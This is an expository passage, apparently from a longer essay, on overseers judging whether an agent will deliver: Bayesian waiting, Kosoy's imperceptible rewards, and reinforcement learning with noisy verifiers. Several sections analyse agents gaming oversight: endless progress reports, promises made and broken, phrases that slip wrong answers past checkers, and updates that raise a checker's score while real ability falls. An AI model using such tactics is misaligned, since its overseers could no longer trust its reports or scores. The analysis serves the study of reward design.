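The law doesn't tell us how large n has to be. Suppose the overseer thinks it equally likely that the agent never presses and that it has a 10% chance of pressing at each step. After n empty steps, the probability of eventual delivery is

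0.9ⁿ/(1 + 0.9ⁿ).

After 20 empty steps, the probability of eventual delivery is about 11%. A heavier-tailed distribution would give more probability to very late presses than the 10% chance does. In one such distribution, the first press comes at step t with probability 1/(t(t + 1)). The chance of no press in n steps is then 1/(n + 1), and the probability of eventual delivery after n empty steps is 1/(n + 2).

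| Empty steps | 0 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance at each step | 50% | 26% | 11% | 0.5% | 0.003% | below 10⁻⁴³% |
| Heavier tail | 50% | 8.3% | 4.5% | 1.9% | 0.98% | 0.1% |

The heavier-tailed belief falls faster at first, because half of its presses come at step 1, but from step 34 onwards it is the higher of the two. It takes 999,999 empty steps to fall below one in a million, compared with 132 for the 10% chance.

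Convergence can be arbitrarily slow. If the chance of no press in n steps is 1/(1 + log₂(n + 1)), the belief in eventual delivery falls below 1% only after about 3 × 10²⁹ steps without a press. The agent that presses when a randomly chosen program halts is an even harder case. The probability of a later press tends to 0 as more steps pass without one, but no computable upper bound on that probability tends to 0, because such a bound would let a program compute Ω.

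An overseer can still decide when to stop waiting. Suppose delivery is worth 1 and each step of waiting subtracts 0.01. Another step is worthwhile as long as the chance of a press at that step is above 1%. If an agent that will eventually deliver has a 10% chance of pressing at each step, the overseer should give up after 21 empty steps. With the heavier tail, the chance of a press at the next step is 1/(n + 2)², so the overseer should give up after eight. In both cases, the agent still has about a 10% chance of delivering eventually when the overseer gives up. The possibility of late presses keeps eventual delivery plausible for longer, but it doesn't make a press at the next step more likely.

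### Profiting from promises

If the overseer rewards the agent according to its belief that the agent will deliver, the agent has a reason to influence that belief. Suppose an agent that will deliver has a 10% chance of pressing at each step and sends a progress report whenever it doesn't press. The overseer thinks an agent that will never deliver has a 90% chance of sending a report at each step. Both kinds of agent are equally likely at the start.

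Each empty step multiplies the odds of delivery by 0.9, and each report divides them by 0.9, so the belief stays at 1/2 for as long as the reports continue. An agent that sends a report at every step and never presses therefore earns 1/2 forever. This doesn't contradict Lévy's law, because the overseer gave probability 0 to an endless series of reports without a press, even though the agent can choose to produce one.

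Rewarding changes in belief removes this endless reward, but with a discount, an agent can still gain by making a promise and breaking it. Suppose a press is due at step 50, and a promise at step 1 raises the overseer's belief from 0.5 to 0.9. If reward at step t has weight 0.95ᵗ, the promise earns 0.38. At step 50, the belief goes to 1 if the agent presses and to 0 if it doesn't, a difference of about 0.077 in discounted reward. An agent that would give up more than this to avoid pressing will make the promise and break it. Without a discount, the later loss would cancel everything the promise gained.

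Moser and colleagues describe the same problem with automatic checks of new agents, where a system that can predict the check can produce whatever passes it. Rewarding an agent only when the guaranteed score rises avoids this problem, because a promise of later results doesn't raise that score. But an honest agent then also gets no reward until it delivers those results.

### Rewards that take an experiment to measure

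Sometimes the agent itself can't see its reward. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the example of someone in Dominica who donates to save a life in Africa and may never see the result. One solution is to replace the hidden reward with its expected value given the history. Kosoy shows that this doesn't change any policy's expected score, if we calculate the score with the same prior. But it changes the regret, which is how far the agent falls short of one that knows the true environment from the start.

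In Kosoy's example, one action always leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which, and both states look the same. The first reward is always 1/2. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that knew which action was better would get 9.5, while one that doesn't know can expect only 5. If the expected reward replaces the real one, both get 5, so the regret seems to vanish even though the agent has learned nothing.

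Kosoy excludes such cases by considering only rewards that depend on how the environment would respond to the agent's actions. An experiment is a policy that is certain to stop in every environment, plus a bounded number assigned to each possible result. Kosoy proves that an experiment can estimate a reward without bias exactly when the reward is continuous and affine. Affine means that a random mixture of two environments is worth the weighted average of their rewards.

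Suppose the reward is the sum of 2⁻ᵗ over all future steps t at which a lamp is lit. The agent tosses a coin until it gets heads. If heads comes on toss T, the agent watches the lamp until step T and reports 1 if the lamp is lit then and 0 if it isn't. The expected report equals the infinite sum, although the agent watches for only two steps on average.

No experiment can do this for "the lamp lights at some time", because that reward isn't continuous. The reward jumps from 0 to 1 even if the lamp first lights after the experiment has almost certainly stopped.

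Experiments may also destroy what they measure. Kosoy imagines an agent that makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers. It can open a shutter to look inside, but opening it makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the paperclips. The agent has to work mostly without looking inside, checking only occasionally.

Kosoy proves a regret bound for environments with finitely many states and actions, where the agent sees the state but has to learn what it is worth. For example, a robot that sorts balls by weight can see which are gold and which are silver, but has to find out which metal is heavier. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the average regret per step is at most a constant times

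∛[(τ + t)(D₁ + 1)(D₂ + 1)(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ))].

Here, t is the longest expected duration of an experiment, τ measures how much reward an agent can lose by starting in a bad state, and D₁ and D₂ measure the complexity of the possible reward functions. The bound requires τ to be finite, which rules out traps.

The algorithm in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* uses Thompson sampling, but acts on each hypothesis for a random length of time and runs an experiment before picking the next. Its bound has a cube root, whereas the corresponding bound for an agent that can see its rewards has a square root. If γ rises from 0.999 to 0.999999, the γ-dependent factor falls about 22-fold with the square root, but only about 8-fold with the cube root.

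An agent can't run experiments after its own death. Kosoy's example is a bodyguard robot that should block a bullet even if this destroys it. The value of the sacrifice depends on what happens afterwards, which the robot can't observe. Kosoy suggests letting an external adviser guide such decisions, but leaves the proof for later work.

### Training with automatic checks

Developers now train many language models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker compares the model's answer with a known solution or runs tests on it. "Verifiable" has a stronger meaning here than in Kelly's work, because the check ends in finite time whether the answer is right or wrong. The overseer never has to wait for a late success, but the checker can make mistakes.

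*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that checkers both reject right answers and accept wrong ones. In one mathematics dataset, over 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker had marked wrong were right. Such a checker may reject 12/36 when the listed solution is 1/3. Language models used as checkers, including GPT-4o, accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that began with a phrase like "Let's solve this problem step by step".

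Cai and colleagues correct the rewards by assuming fixed error rates. Let ρ₀ be the probability that the checker accepts a wrong answer and ρ₁ the probability that it rejects a right one, with ρ₀ + ρ₁ < 1. If the checker's verdict is R, the corrected reward is

(R − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

For example, if ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.3, the reward is 1.5 for an accepted answer and −1/6 for a rejected one. The average reward is then 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 1/6 = 1 for a right answer and 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 1/6 = 0 for a wrong one.

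Their other correction needs only ρ₁. It gives accepted answers a weight of ρ₁ and rejected ones ρ₁ − 1, or 0.3 and −0.7 in the example. Right answers then have an average weight of 0 and wrong ones −0.6, so training pushes the model away from wrong answers. To estimate ρ₁, they have a small language model recheck a random sample of the rejected answers.

A common training method scores each answer relative to others for the same question by subtracting the average of the group's rewards and dividing by their spread. This normalization would cancel out the first correction, so Cai and colleagues apply the corrections without it. They report that training with either correction beats uncorrected training on mathematics problems and comes close to training with perfect rewards.

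The formulas assume that the error rates don't depend on the answer. A model breaks this assumption if it learns which opening phrase gets more of its wrong answers past the checker. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real errors can depend on content, and they treat their rates as averages. They also tested noise that violates the assumption and report that the corrections still helped.

A checker with a time limit can mislead even if it makes no mistakes within that limit. Moser and colleagues describe a program that solves ten tasks, but too slowly for the checker to give it any credit. Each update makes the program solve one task quickly and stop solving another. After five updates, all approved by the checker, the checker's score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation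 with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss. They leave open how fast the true score can fall if the system adapts to the schedule of these longer evaluations.
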